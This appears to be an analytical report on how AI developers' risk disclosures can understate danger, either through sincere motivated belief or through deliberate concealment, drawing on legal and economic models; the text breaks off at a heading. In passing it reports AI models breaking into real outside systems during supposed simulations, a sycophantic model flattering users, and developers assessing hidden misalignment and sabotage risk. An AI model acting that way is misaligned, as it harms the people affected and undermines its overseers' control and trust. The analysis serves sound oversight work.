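# Honest misjudgment and deliberate concealment in AI developers' statements about risk

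## What developers say about risk, and two ways it can be wrong

The companies that train the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, are everyone else's main source of information about the dangers of those models. A *risk disclosure* is any statement by such a developer to the public, investors or a regulator about how dangerous its models are or how well it manages the danger. The dangers include help with cyberattacks and biological weapons, and misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its makers did not intend. A developer that understates a risk may have misjudged it or may be hiding what it knows. Courts and legislatures treat these two failures very differently, but the people who rely on the disclosure mostly cannot tell them apart and face the same danger either way.

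### The documents and their readers

The most routine risk disclosure is the system card, which a developer publishes alongside a new model to report the tests it ran and how the model did. A *frontier AI framework* is a more general document in which a large developer says how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk. Anthropic describes its framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), as voluntary. Other frameworks respond to statutes. On May 28, OpenAI (2026) supplemented its older Preparedness Framework with the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company's practices fit California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The new document covers models that the company has deployed externally, and covers internal use only in some cases, for the risk that a model gets around oversight.

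Risk reports come closest to an outright estimate of danger. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), a trial run, put the risk that misaligned actions by the company's models would contribute substantially to a catastrophe at "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic issued the first regular report under version 3 of its policy in February 2026. The next one, published on August 14, raised the company's rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

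Developers also publish incident reports. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), for example, describes four occasions when its Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests that were supposed to be simulations.

Securities filings are the newest source of developers' statements about risk. A company that wants to sell stock to the public in the United States must first file a form called an S-1, which lists the "risk factors" that could hurt investors. Anthropic's became public in October 2026. Its risk factors fill 93 of 335 pages, compared with 38 pages for SpaceX (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*), and run to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 for Meta when it went public (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). Anthropic warned in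 it of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". But the length of the section is a poor measure of candor, because a risk factor usually states that something could happen without indicating how likely it is, so a company can list many disasters without committing itself to any estimate.

Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, set the filing beside the 10% to 25% chance that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has given for AI destroying humanity. That figure does not by itself contradict the "low" in the August risk report, because Amodei was talking about AI as a whole and the report is about the company's own models as of July 15. Comparing what a developer says with what it believes only works if both concern the same event.

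Investors, competitors, and the officials who enforce the California and European rules all read these documents. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, reports that researchers at AI companies study one another's system cards and risk reports to learn how rivals handle practical problems, but often find too little detail to be useful. Developers also make statements to legislators. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reproduces a critic's complaint about a letter in which Anthropic told Congress that its security incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration". The company later walked the letter back.

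### Why the readers know less

Cotra, who works at METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI models, writes of a "massive information asymmetry" between the companies and outside scientists. Part of the asymmetry is that the developer has the training records, the logs and the unreleased models, which it may use internally for months. Anthropic's August report covered one such model, known only as Model 2, which the company has no plans to release.

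The developer also decides what to publish. Even a developer that invites an *outside assessor* (an evaluator or auditor who judges its risk independently of it) keeps much of that control. When Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined Anthropic's August report for METR, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, they worked solely from the company's internal version of it. Anthropic could have vetoed their review, but it asked for no redactions. A second METR team, which examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, saw far more evidence, including internal training metrics, benchmark scores for unreleased models, and interviews with staff. But according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence the team had found most informative,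 saying it could help competitors go faster. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* says that risk reports have made the company more transparent but "still largely rely on self-reporting".

Nobody inside or outside the companies has a settled way to measure some of these risks. Cotra makes this point about loss of control, and finds the companies' claims too imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove. On its contents page, for example, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) calls severe hidden misalignment "very unlikely" overall, based on supporting claims that it is "unlikely" on one line of evidence and "somewhat unlikely" on another. Readers have to guess whether "very unlikely" means one in fifty or one in ten thousand.

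Most of these examples come from Anthropic because it publishes more than its rivals do, so their number is a poor reason to think worse of it. A company that says almost nothing about risk gives outsiders almost no claims to check. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gives Anthropic the highest overall grade, partly for transparency, and fails xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral.

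### The legal vocabulary

When a disclosure turns out to be wrong, a court's options depend heavily on fault. *Negligence* is a failure to take reasonable care, which a court judges by an objective standard, not by what the defendant believed. Following industry custom is not always a defense. In *Catastrophic Liability*, Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) cite a 1932 case in which a tugboat owner breached its duty by carrying no working radio receiver, even though few tugs carried one, because a receiver cost so little compared with the cargo that sank. *Strict liability* is a duty to pay for causing harm or making a false statement, without proof of fault.

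Securities fraud is much harder for a plaintiff to prove because it requires *scienter*, a guilty state of mind, which means intent or, in most US courts, recklessness. Investors already bring such cases over AI, and Bloomberg Government's *Overpromising Gen AI's Abilities Creates a Pitfall for Companies* (2025) sorts them into suits over exaggerated abilities and suits over understated risks. The understated risks in its examples are all commercial, not dangers to the public. Reddit, for instance, allegedly knew it was losing search traffic to Google's AI summaries.

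All of these apply after the event. *Ex ante regulation*, by contrast, means rules that apply before harm occurs, such as mandatory tests, audits or approval. *Discovery* is the stage of a lawsuit in which each side can compel the other to hand over documents and testimony. It is one of the few ways an outsider can find out what a company believed when it spoke.

### Splitting an understatement in two

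A little notation helps here. It is this report's own illustration, and no court or statute uses it. Fix some event, say that a particular model contributes to a catastrophe within a year of its release. Let *p* be the probability that a neutral and fully informed assessor would give it, *b* the probability the developer believes, and *s* the probability the developer states. Then

p − s = (p − b) + (b − s)

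The left side is the whole understatement, the difference between what readers should have heard and what they heard. The term p − b is the part due to mistaken belief, and b − s is the part due to misreporting.

Suppose p is 2% and the developer states 0.2%. Readers who believe the statement underestimate the risk by 1.8 percentage points, or a factor of ten. Whether the developer misjudged the risk or concealed it depends on b, which readers cannot see.

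| The developer | Believes (b) | Error of belief (p − b) | Misreport (b − s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sincere optimist | 0.2% | 1.8 points | 0 |
| Concealer | 2% | 0 | 1.8 points |
| Mixed case | 0.8% | 1.2 points | 0.6 points |

*Sincere optimism* is stating a lower risk than the available evidence supports while believing the statement. *Concealment* is stating a lower risk than one believes exists, or withholding known facts so that others underestimate it. All three developers in the table publish the same sentence about the same model, and any catastrophe would be equally bad in each case. The mixed developer is probably the most realistic. It has persuaded itself that the risk is 0.8%, when the evidence supports 2%, and it publishes a figure lower still. Two thirds of the understatement is an honest mistake and one third is a misreport.

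The terms can also have opposite signs. If the true risk is 2%, a developer that believes it is 5% but states 2% has understated its belief by three percentage points and, by luck, given readers the correct figure. This is concealment by the definition above, even though no reader ends up with an estimate that is too low.

Real disclosures seldom allow this arithmetic, because s is usually a word and p is a judgment about an event that may happen once or never. Checking *calibration*, the match between stated or believed probabilities and how often the events happen, takes many events. Readers can still use the split to decide what to ask. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its filters against bioweapons questions had been off for contractors' conversations for eleven months, affecting about 133 million exchanges. It said it had not noticed. rud.is (2026), a personal site, points out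 that Anthropic had to revise an earlier rating of chemical and biological risk after discovering the problem. If Anthropic's account is right, the earlier rating was an error of belief and b − s was zero. But outsiders have only that account to go on, and the error would have looked the same to them if someone had known all along.

In reviewing the February report, METR (2026) found that Anthropic had summarized a staff survey in a way that counted one missing answer as a "no". This made the risk look lower, but the miscount alone does not show whether Anthropic was careless or deliberately understated the risk. METR agreed with the report's conclusion that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was very low, but found the report's evidence inadequate to establish it. METR was persuaded partly by evidence that had emerged since the model's release.

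### Three cases that strain the division

A statement about risk can be true and still mislead. The public version of Anthropic's August report acknowledged that AI had sped up the company's research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) explains that Anthropic's own policy sets the threshold for dramatic acceleration at a doubling of the pace that is plausibly due to AI. In *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Brinsa (2026) compares the public sentence with the private version that METR read. There, Anthropic's central estimate was just under two, which it thought more likely too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than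 "less than two". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

The public sentence accurately stated Anthropic's best guess, and nothing in Brinsa's account shows an intent to mislead. But the sentence left out Anthropic's uncertainty, which spanned the threshold that mattered. The notation treats b as a single number, but a belief is a range, and a developer can accurately report the middle of that range while omitting its upper end. The notation also leaves open whether s is what the words literally mean or what a reasonable reader takes from them. The second reading is more useful because readers act on what they understood, though it makes s open to argument. The law already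 takes roughly this approach, since an omission can make a true statement misleading.

**Engineers and executives may disagree about the risk.** The formula needs a single belief, b, but people within a company may hold different ones. Anthropic acknowledged in its S-1 that worry about existential risk exists "within our organization", and METR found no consensus among its staff on how much of the research speedup came from AI. Suppose the engineers who tested a model put the risk at 2%, the executives who approve the disclosure put it at 0.2%, and the company publishes 0.2%. The whole understatement is honest error if b is the executives' belief and misreport if b is the engineers', even though the engineers made no statement and the executives believed the published figure. How to judge the case then depends largely on why the engineers' warning never reached the executives. It may have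 been lost among ordinary emails, or somebody may have preferred that it not be written down.

A company can also have information that nobody there knows about. On July 30, Anthropic disclosed three of its security incidents after an AI-run search of about 141,000 transcripts. The search had missed a set of transcripts, which staff found in August while gathering material for METR. That set contained a fourth incident, dating from January. (A much wider scan, of some 481 million transcripts, found nothing else as bad.) The record of the fourth incident was therefore already in the company's files on July 30, but by Anthropic's account nobody there knew about it. Under the definitions, this counts as error, which seems right, but "the developer knew" means little until someone specifies who or what counts as the developer.

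Suppose a firm believes a risk is 0.2% and reports 0.2%, but would have believed 2% had it run an obvious test. The firm has reported its belief accurately. Yet if it skipped the test because it feared the answer, which is *deliberate ignorance*, "honest error" is too generous a description. Kierans and colleagues recount research on Japan's nuclear industry before the Fukushima disaster that found "strategic overlooking of 'uncomfortable knowledge'" beneath formal compliance. Everyone involved in such a system may be sincere when they sign.

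This case also raises a problem with the definition of p. An assessor who read all the firm's files would find no test result and might also say 0.2%, in which case the firm has not understated the risk. For there to be a gap, "fully informed" has to include what a careful developer could reasonably have found out, and "available evidence" has to include evidence the firm could have obtained. Under that reading, a missing test doesn't count against a developer if no useful test exists. Developers do face this problem in practice. By the August report, Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research had saturated, meaning that its models scored too near the top for the results to be very informative, and in the S-1 it warned that its ability to measure how well aligned its models are "may decline".

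### The claim to test

Fraud law addresses b − s, the gap between what a developer believes and what it states, but readers are left unprepared by p − s, the gap between the real risk and the stated risk. If a law against lying worked perfectly, every developer would state what it believed. The concealer's published figure would rise from 0.2% to 2%, and the mixed developer's would rise to 0.8%, still less than half the real risk. The sincere optimist would still publish 0.2%, because it believes that figure.

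The rest of this report tests the general form of that result, the claim that laws against lying do not affect honest error. The claim looks almost true by definition because the arithmetic holds b fixed, but b might change. A company that fears a fraud suit may check its beliefs more carefully before publishing them, and it may also decide that it is safer not to know some things.

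## How well-informed people come to understate a risk sincerely

A developer knows more than outsiders do, so its belief about a risk is probably often closer to the truth than theirs. But extra information only helps people who weigh it evenly, and people who would prefer a particular answer tend not to. The result is *motivated belief*, a sincere belief shaped by what the holder benefits from believing. In the notation above, a motivated believer can have a large p − b and a b − s of zero.

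People can hold a motivated belief without knowing the truth and suppressing it. Moore (2016), in *Always the hero to ourselves*, notes that most research on self-deception offers no evidence that people hold two contradictory beliefs at once. Psychologists have mostly documented the strategies people use when their conduct conflicts with their good opinion of themselves.

### Experiments on self-serving judgment

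Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues (1995), in *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining*, gave pairs of students the file of a real Texas lawsuit in which an injured motorcyclist sued a driver for $100,000. One student played the plaintiff and the other the defendant. Each privately guessed what a judge would award, with a cash bonus for a close guess, and then the two tried to settle while delay cost them both money. When the students knew their roles before they read the file, the plaintiffs' guesses were about $18,500 higher than the defendants', and 28% of pairs failed to settle. When they learned their roles after reading the file, the gap was about $6,900 and 6% of pairs failed to settle.

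Both groups read the same pages and could earn the same bonus, so the students had no reason to misstate their private guesses. Most of the bias seems to have arisen as they read and decided which facts were important. In follow-up work, warning students about the bias did not narrow the gap, but asking them to list the weaknesses in their own case cut it to under $5,000.

Professionals are susceptible too. *Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits* (Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore, 2002) describes a study of 139 auditors at one of the Big Four accounting firms. Each judged five ambiguous pieces of accounting. Half imagined that the company under audit had hired them, and the other half imagined working for a different company that did business with it. Without being offered a bribe, the auditors who imagined the company as their client were on average 30% more likely to find that its accounts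 followed the rules. The study is weaker evidence of sincerity than the bargaining experiment, since some of the auditors may have played the part they thought the researchers had given them. But a real client pays fees for years, which probably puts more pressure on an auditor than an imagined client does.

New evidence does not necessarily remove the bias. Bénabou (2013), in *Groupthink*, reviews two studies in which people received several rounds of accurate data about how their IQ ranked against others', and were paid for reporting their beliefs accurately. They adjusted too little after bad news, and came closer to the statistically correct adjustment after good news. The bias disappeared when the experimenters assigned ranks at random, so that a low rank did not reflect on anyone, which suggests that the bias did not come from difficulty with the arithmetic.

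### How a firm misleads without a liar

All of that concerns individuals. In *Organized illusions*, the legal scholar Donald Langevoort (1997) tried to explain how whole companies come to mislead people, starting from a puzzle in securities law. In the typical large fraud suit, investors accuse managers of hiding bad news when the company was not selling shares. The company had nothing direct to gain and the truth was going to come out anyway, so it was unclear why managers would lie. One existing answer was that managers lie when they face a "last period", meaning that the truth would bankrupt the company and they would lose their jobs. Langevoort accepted this answer but thought it covered only some of the cases.

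Langevoort's first addition concerns the reports that senior managers receive. Lower-level managers have their own careers to protect, and they may soften bad news before passing it up. Suppose engineers put a risk at 2%, and managers at each of three levels report only 60% of the figure they receive. The executives will hear about 0.43%. Nobody in the chain has done anything dramatic, and the executives can publish the figure in good faith. Langevoort asks whether the resulting misinformation is securities fraud at all.

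Organizations rely on shared assumptions about what they are good at and what matters, because people could not get their work done if they questioned everything. Langevoort argues that these assumptions act as "perceptual filters", so managers may fail to recognize a problem even without selfish subordinates. His example is Intel, which slowly lost its lead in a type of memory chip between 1971 and 1991 before it moved successfully into microprocessors. If Intel's managers misread their own business for that long, he suggests, they may also have described it wrongly to investors.

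Optimism then leads to commitment, and commitment makes it harder to give up the optimism. Langevoort calls this the "optimism-commitment whipsaw", and *The Organizational Psychology of Hyper-Competition* (Langevoort 2002) applies it to the energy company Enron. Early success persuaded Enron's people that they had special skill, when they may just have been lucky or first, and they took bigger risks. When the bets went wrong, they saw the losses as a problem they could fix with more effort. They thought of concealment at first as a way to gain time, but they were trapped by the time they faced the facts.

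Langevoort stresses that this account of Enron is speculation, and he wrote it before the main trials. A jury convicted Enron's former chief executive, Jeffrey Skilling, of fraud in 2006. The conviction is compatible with the whipsaw, which ends in deception, but it shows the problem with treating sincerity as a fixed trait of a company. The same people can start out sincerely optimistic and end up concealing the truth, with no obvious moment when they changed.

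Langevoort argues that companies that fool themselves can survive competition because confidence is useful. Confident people persist, take risks and win others over, and a company's belief in its own destiny can motivate staff enough to make the belief partly true. In *Selling Hope, Selling Risk*, he calls such biases "survival traits". In *Self-Deception and Regulatory Compliance* (The Regulatory Review, 2016), he adds that when enforcement is lax, overconfidence brings large rewards, and the risk-takers inside a firm gain status and push for more risk. A company may benefit from its optimism every week and be harmed by it once in twenty years, and until then it will probably outperform a more realistic rival.

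The misleading statement comes last in this process and may be its most innocent part. An executive reads a summary that several people have softened, interprets it through assumptions that have served the company well, and signs a disclosure that matches what they believe. Langevoort (2019) likewise argues in *Disasters and Disclosures* that misleading statements by companies on the edge of a catastrophe need not be intentional. He cites research on the vocal signs of cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when new facts clash with their prior commitments. This dissonance can blind them to the truth. An order to tell the truth has little effect on people who think they are already doing so.

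### When denial spreads

Langevoort explains how optimism gets into a company. Bénabou, an economist, modeled why it can spread among people who have all seen the same warning.

In the model, a group works on a joint project. Everyone first sees the same news, which is good with probability q and bad otherwise. Effort on the project is worth θ_H after good news and a smaller amount, θ_L, after bad news. Each person then decides whether to put in effort, which has a cost, and eventually receives

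θ × [α × own effort + (1 − α) × average effort of the others].

So α measures how far people's fortunes depend on what they do themselves, and 1 − α how far they depend on their colleagues.

Bénabou assumes that people enjoy hope and suffer from dread between hearing news about a project and seeing its result. Someone who hears bad news can accept it, stop working on the project and feel worse, or explain it away, feel better and carry on with a project they should have dropped. There is a limit to how far people can fool themselves, because they know they tend to dismiss bad news, so they discount their own optimism accordingly.

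Whether someone accepts or denies bad news depends partly on what their colleagues do. If θ_L is negative, pressing on after bad news destroys value, so colleagues in denial are doing damage. Anyone who accepts the news must also accept that everyone else is making things worse, which makes the truth more painful and denial more tempting. Bénabou calls this "Mutually Assured Delusion". If θ_L is positive, misplaced enthusiasm still helps the group, so denial by some people makes the truth easier for others to bear and makes them less likely to deny it too.

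Denial can take over the whole group when

(1 − q)(θ_H − θ_L) < (1 − α)(−θ_L).

The left side is the difference in value between the good and bad states, multiplied by the chance of bad news. Bénabou interprets it as the basic incentive to believe in the good state, setting aside any harm from other people's mistakes. The right side is that harm, measured as the loss that everyone else's delusion inflicts on each person after bad news. When the right side is larger, and the weight people give to hope and dread falls within a certain range, the same group could settle into either of two stable patterns, in which everyone faces bad news or everyone denies it and keeps working on a harmful project.

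For example, suppose good news has a probability of 80%, and effort is worth 1 after good news and −1 after bad. The left side is then 0.2 × 2 = 0.4. The right side is the share of each person's payoff that depends on colleagues, so the condition holds if that share is 70% and fails if it is 30%. People whose payoffs depend heavily on one another are therefore more prone to collective denial, even though they have the most to lose from it. This differs from ordinary herding because nobody in the model copies anyone else or infers anything from a colleague's confidence.

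In a hierarchy, managers have more influence over workers' beliefs than the reverse, because a manager's bad decision can put workers out of a job, while workers' misplaced effort does the manager little harm. Bénabou shows that when this imbalance is large enough, the manager's attitude to bad news depends mainly on the manager's own temperament, and the workers sincerely come to share the manager's realism or denial rather than feigning it to flatter. According to the legal scholar Paredes, chief executives may start out overconfident because they have a great deal of control and rarely face a serious challenge.

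One of Bénabou's own examples fits this account badly. An earlier draft, *Groupthink* (Bénabou 2008), quotes the physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Feynman found that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000, which would mean losing one shuttle, on average, in 300 years of daily flights. The engineers had clearly not taken their beliefs from their leaders. NASA looks more like Langevoort's case, in which people lower down have a realistic estimate but it does not reach senior managers.

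Bénabou acknowledged that nobody had yet formally studied motivated thinking at the level of a firm or a market, and he relied on case studies and official inquiries. There is some laboratory evidence that optimism is contagious. In a study reported in the University of Texas at Austin's *Wishful Betting Can Contaminate Financial Markets, Study Shows* (2009), Seybert and Bloomfield found that by the end of trading, prices were too extreme and the average investor was too optimistic. But they suggest that investors take one another's purchases as a sign of value, which is closer to herding than to Bénabou's mechanism.

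Still, his list of the enterprises most at risk seems to describe AI development: new and complex technology, usually profitable results, a small chance of disaster, and participants who cannot easily leave. The condition may fit the industry even better than it fits a single company. An employee who thinks that rival developers will continue anyway gains little safety from facing the danger alone, and doing so makes the future look grimmer. This is an inference from the model, and nobody seems to have tested it on AI companies.

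### Who joins and who stays

A company's average belief can also change without anyone changing their mind. If half the staff think a risk is 0.5% and half think it is 3.5%, the average is 2%. If the more worried employees then leave faster, or fewer people like them apply, and their share of the staff falls to a fifth, the average drops to 1.1%. Rasmusen (1992) describes a similar effect in investment, where the estimates for adopted projects tend to look overoptimistic because firms never adopt projects with low estimates.

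Langevoort argues that competitive firms encourage overconfidence through the way they hire and promote. They hire for confidence and persistence and promote the people who deliver, who with each promotion come to credit their success to their own talent. People inclined to worry or doubt become rarer toward the top, especially those who doubt the company's beliefs about itself. Bénabou cites related work by the economist Van den Steen, in which managers with a strong vision attract employees who already share it.

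Some employees who were worried about risk have left AI companies. Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's research on controlling very capable AI, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Daniel Kokotajlo left the same spring, having lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly. A few well-known departures are not enough to establish how the average belief at OpenAI changed, though. Leike also went to work at Anthropic, so his departure did not reduce the number of worried people across AI companies as a whole.

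Because people choose where they work, a developer may end up with staff who are pessimistic about AI in general but optimistic about their own company's models, which are the models its risk reports cover. Anthropic's chief executive takes the danger of human extinction seriously, and so do many of the people the company recruits. But someone who thinks AI is dangerous and still takes a job building it has usually concluded that the company they join handles the danger better than others would, and people who doubt that have a reason to stay away.

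Sorting matters most when a developer offers its employees' opinions as evidence of safety, as Anthropic did with the staff survey in its February report. Even a perfectly counted survey leaves out people who resigned or never applied. However, METR found disagreement among Anthropic's staff, so the sorting there is clearly incomplete.

### Safety judgments that developers corrected

Outsiders rarely see any of this happen inside an AI company. The closest they come is reading a developer's own account of a judgment it later withdrew.

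The most informative example comes from OpenAI. On April 25, 2025, the company released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, that made it markedly sycophantic. The updated model flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulses. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it explained that its automated tests had looked good and that users in a trial had liked the new version, but some expert testers had said that the model's behavior felt slightly off. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process, and it decided to trust the favorable results over the testers' impressions. It later said this decision was wrong.

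The warning was not filtered out on the way up, since it reached the people who made the decision. They gave it too little weight, and the evidence they preferred also favored releasing a popular product. Motivated belief could explain this, but so could an ordinary mistake, because companies have good reasons to trust measurements over hunches. Deliberate concealment fits the facts poorly, since millions of users were bound to notice the flattery at once. But this account comes from OpenAI, which has reasons to describe an embarrassment as a misjudgment.

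Anthropic's missing bioweapons filters, which forced it to revise an earlier risk rating, are a different kind of failure. By the company's account, the mistake came from not checking rather than from weighing the evidence badly. The revision shows that the published rating was wrong and that Anthropic was willing to say so, but it offers little evidence of why no one checked. A company may put off a check without ever deciding to, either because it expects good news or because it is busy.

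The third case is the letter to Congress, later corrected, in which Anthropic blamed a misconfiguration for its security incidents. People tend to blame their failures on circumstances, so the letter's writers may well have believed what they wrote, but a lobbyist who believed none of it could have written the same thing. This correction is the least informative of the three about sincerity, because a letter to legislators is advocacy and the writers had an obvious motive to make the incidents sound minor.

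A correction does not prove that the original statement was honest. Langevoort describes a "duty to correct" in securities law, under which a company that misstated something in good faith must correct it once it discovers the truth. A company that had been lying and feared exposure might publish the same correction. All three errors made the danger look smaller, as motivated belief would predict, but three cases are weak evidence, and a developer that admitted overstating a risk would get less press coverage.

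### Whether experience corrects the error

A serious objection to all of these mechanisms is that AI developers should learn to correct for them. They employ some of the best quantitative researchers in the world. They have data, reputations to protect and rivals eager to point out their mistakes, and they make similar judgments about one model after another. Students guessing at a court award have none of these advantages. People in some fields do learn this way, such as weather forecasters, who find out every day whether it rained and are known for being well calibrated.

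But feedback works less reliably when it reflects on the person receiving it. Bénabou cites a study of mutual fund managers, who see their results every year. They traded more aggressively on their own judgment after a good year but did not lose confidence to the same degree after a bad one, and the researchers could not rule out that they made no adjustment at all. The business magazine Raconteur reports that among 3,273 Japanese companies over 12 years, those that missed their earnings targets often announced higher ones for the next period. That may reflect strategy more than belief, since the companies were trying to win back investors.

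The 2008 financial crisis is closer to the AI case, because the experts had excellent data and the disaster they misjudged was rare. In 2005, a senior executive at the mortgage lender Countrywide said that his company had "a wealth of information we didn't have before" and could price the risk, a remark Bénabou quotes in his draft. Analysts at the banks that issued mortgage securities understood fairly well how much they would lose if house prices fell, but they thought a fall very unlikely, even after prices had begun to drop nationwide. Many insiders were evidently sincere, since people do not usually lose their own money to keep up a lie. Mid-level managers in the mortgage securities business were more likely than property lawyers, or than analysts who covered other industries, to buy a house at the peak, and they were slower to sell afterwards.

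People have few chances to learn from rare events. The sincere optimist in the earlier table puts the risk at 0.2% when the evidence supports 2%. If each model carries an independent 2% risk, the developer has about an 82% chance of getting through ten releases without a catastrophe, and the chance of at least one catastrophe doesn't exceed 50% until the 35th release. Meanwhile, each release without a catastrophe will seem to slightly confirm the lower figure.

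NASA's space shuttle flew 24 successful missions before the flight that destroyed Challenger. If the engineers were right that 1 flight in 100 would fail, the probability of 24 successes in a row was about 79%. The managers could point to a perfect record, but that record was nearly as likely under the engineers' estimate as under their own lower one.

Reputation helps only as far as outsiders can see the mistake, and neither they nor the developer can see a mistake about a rare catastrophe until the catastrophe happens. AI companies do get fast feedback on smaller failures. OpenAI learned about the flattery within days, and a model that breaks into a real system leaves a record that somebody can find. A developer could treat such failures as evidence about the larger danger if it decides beforehand which ones would change its estimate. If it waits until afterwards, it can explain each one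 away, just as it can always plausibly blame a break-in on a misconfigured test.

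## Knowing and hiding, and choosing not to know

Some developers understate a risk they have judged correctly. Their staff have found a hazard, and the people who approve the disclosure know about it and have to decide whether to tell anyone. Economists usually treat this decision as weighing the gain from concealment against the possible punishment.

### When hiding pays

Let G be what the developer gains by hiding the hazard, such as the profit from releasing a model on time. Let q be the chance that outsiders find out (not the chance of good news, as in Bénabou's model), and let F be the penalty if they do, counting fines, damages and lost business. A developer that cares only about money will conceal the hazard if

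G > qF.

F covers only the extra cost of having hidden the hazard. Damages that the developer would owe even if it had given a warning don't discourage hiding it.

Suppose the gain from hiding, G, is $100 million and the penalty if exposed, F, is $1 billion. The developer then comes out ahead by hiding, in expectation, whenever the chance of exposure is below 10%. The expected penalty is $50 million at a 5% chance of exposure, which is less than the gain, and $200 million at 20%, which is more.

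A legislature could leave q at 5% and triple F, which would raise the expected penalty to $150 million. But a larger penalty gives the developer more reason to keep things out of writing, which can lower q. If its precautions cut the chance of exposure to 2.5%, the expected penalty drops to $75 million and hiding pays again. Shapira and Zingales (2026) make this objection in *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?*, where they suggest that heavier sanctions may encourage companies to suppress information.

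Delay also weakens the penalty. If the developer discounts the future at 10% a year, a $1 billion penalty due in ten years counts as about $386 million today, and the break-even chance of exposure rises from 10% to 26%.

The managers who decide whether to disclose a hazard have shorter time horizons than the company. Suppose the chance of eventual exposure is 50%, and the company's expected penalty of $500 million is far more than it would gain by hiding the hazard. The manager who signs the disclosure gets a $1 million bonus for an on-time release, and would lose $10 million in pay and reputation if the truth came out before retirement. If the chance of exposure before retirement is only 5%, the manager's expected loss is $500,000, which is less than the bonus. The manager therefore expects to gain by hiding a hazard that the shareholders would want disclosed.

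Concealment is also a matter of degree. In a model by Subrahmanyam (2002), in *Chicanery, Intelligence, and Financial Market Equilibrium*, the manager of a poor company decides how heavily to doctor a report. Heavier doctoring is more likely to fool an outside analyst, and more likely to attract a regulator. Let m be the chance of fooling the analyst, D the extra pay for doing so, C the penalty, and k the rate at which the risk of detection grows with m. The manager's best choice is

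m = D / (2kC).

If the extra pay is $4 million, the penalty is $10 million and k is one half, the manager aims for a 40% chance of success. Doubling the penalty lowers this to 20%, and no finite penalty brings it to zero. AI risk disclosures seem well suited to this sort of shading, because a developer can stretch a word like "unlikely" some way before it becomes plainly false.

### Why silence does not give a developer away

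According to a well-known argument in economics, hiding bad news by staying silent shouldn't work at all. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version in 1981. Suppose ten developers have models with risks of 1%, 2% and so on up to 10%. Each has measured its own risk and can prove the figure for free. Nobody can lie, but anyone may stay silent.

If all ten are silent, readers assume the average, 5.5%. The five safest developers look worse than they are, so they publish. Readers now know that any silent developer is between 6% and 10%, and they assume 8%, so the developers at 6% and 7% publish as well. The average among the silent climbs to 9% and then to 9.5%, until only the developer at 10% stays silent and readers can infer its risk. Economists call this "unraveling". If it happened with AI, the law could concentrate on punishing outright lies.

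Polinsky and Shavell (2012) point out in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* that this argument fails when readers cannot tell a developer that is hiding a result from one that never ran the test. Take the same ten risk levels, but suppose that only half of developers have tested. Those that found a risk of 7% or more do best by staying quiet. Readers realize that some silent developers are hiding a result, but most have none to hide, and the average risk of all silent developers is about 6.4%. Readers therefore assign that figure even to a developer that knows its risk is 10%. If nine in ten had tested, only those that found 9% or 10% would still gain by staying quiet, and readers would take silence to mean a risk of about 8.1%.

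So silence protects a developer less when readers know which tests it has run, but readers of AI disclosures mostly don't know. Kierans and colleagues complain that AI companies reveal little about their testing procedures, and readers can't tell when a developer has run a test and left it out of its system card.

The argument also assumes that a firm can easily prove how risky its product is. Polinsky and Shavell assume it can do so by publishing results that a reputable independent body has confirmed. No such test exists for the risk that a model escapes human control. A developer with a safe model would have to give outsiders access to its logs and unreleased models, and rivals might learn from them. The outsiders could still offer only a judgment, not proof. Careful developers therefore have innocent reasons to be vague, and developers that are hiding risks can imitate them. Naive readers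 make the problem worse. In the model in *Products Liability, Signaling and Disclosure*, even a small share of buyers who always assume a product is safe reduces the incentive to disclose voluntarily.

Finally, someone has to punish silence. In Polinsky and Shavell's model, customers do this by buying less, because the product might hurt them. But much of the danger from advanced AI would fall on people who aren't customers, and a company buying a coding assistant has little self-interested reason to pay less for it because of a small risk to everyone. Shapira and Zingales review research that found that harming third parties does little damage to a company's reputation compared with cheating those it has contracts with.

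This also hurts honest developers. In Subrahmanyam's model, a good company with an honest manager sells for less than it is worth, because investors cannot rule out that its report is doctored.

### DuPont and C8

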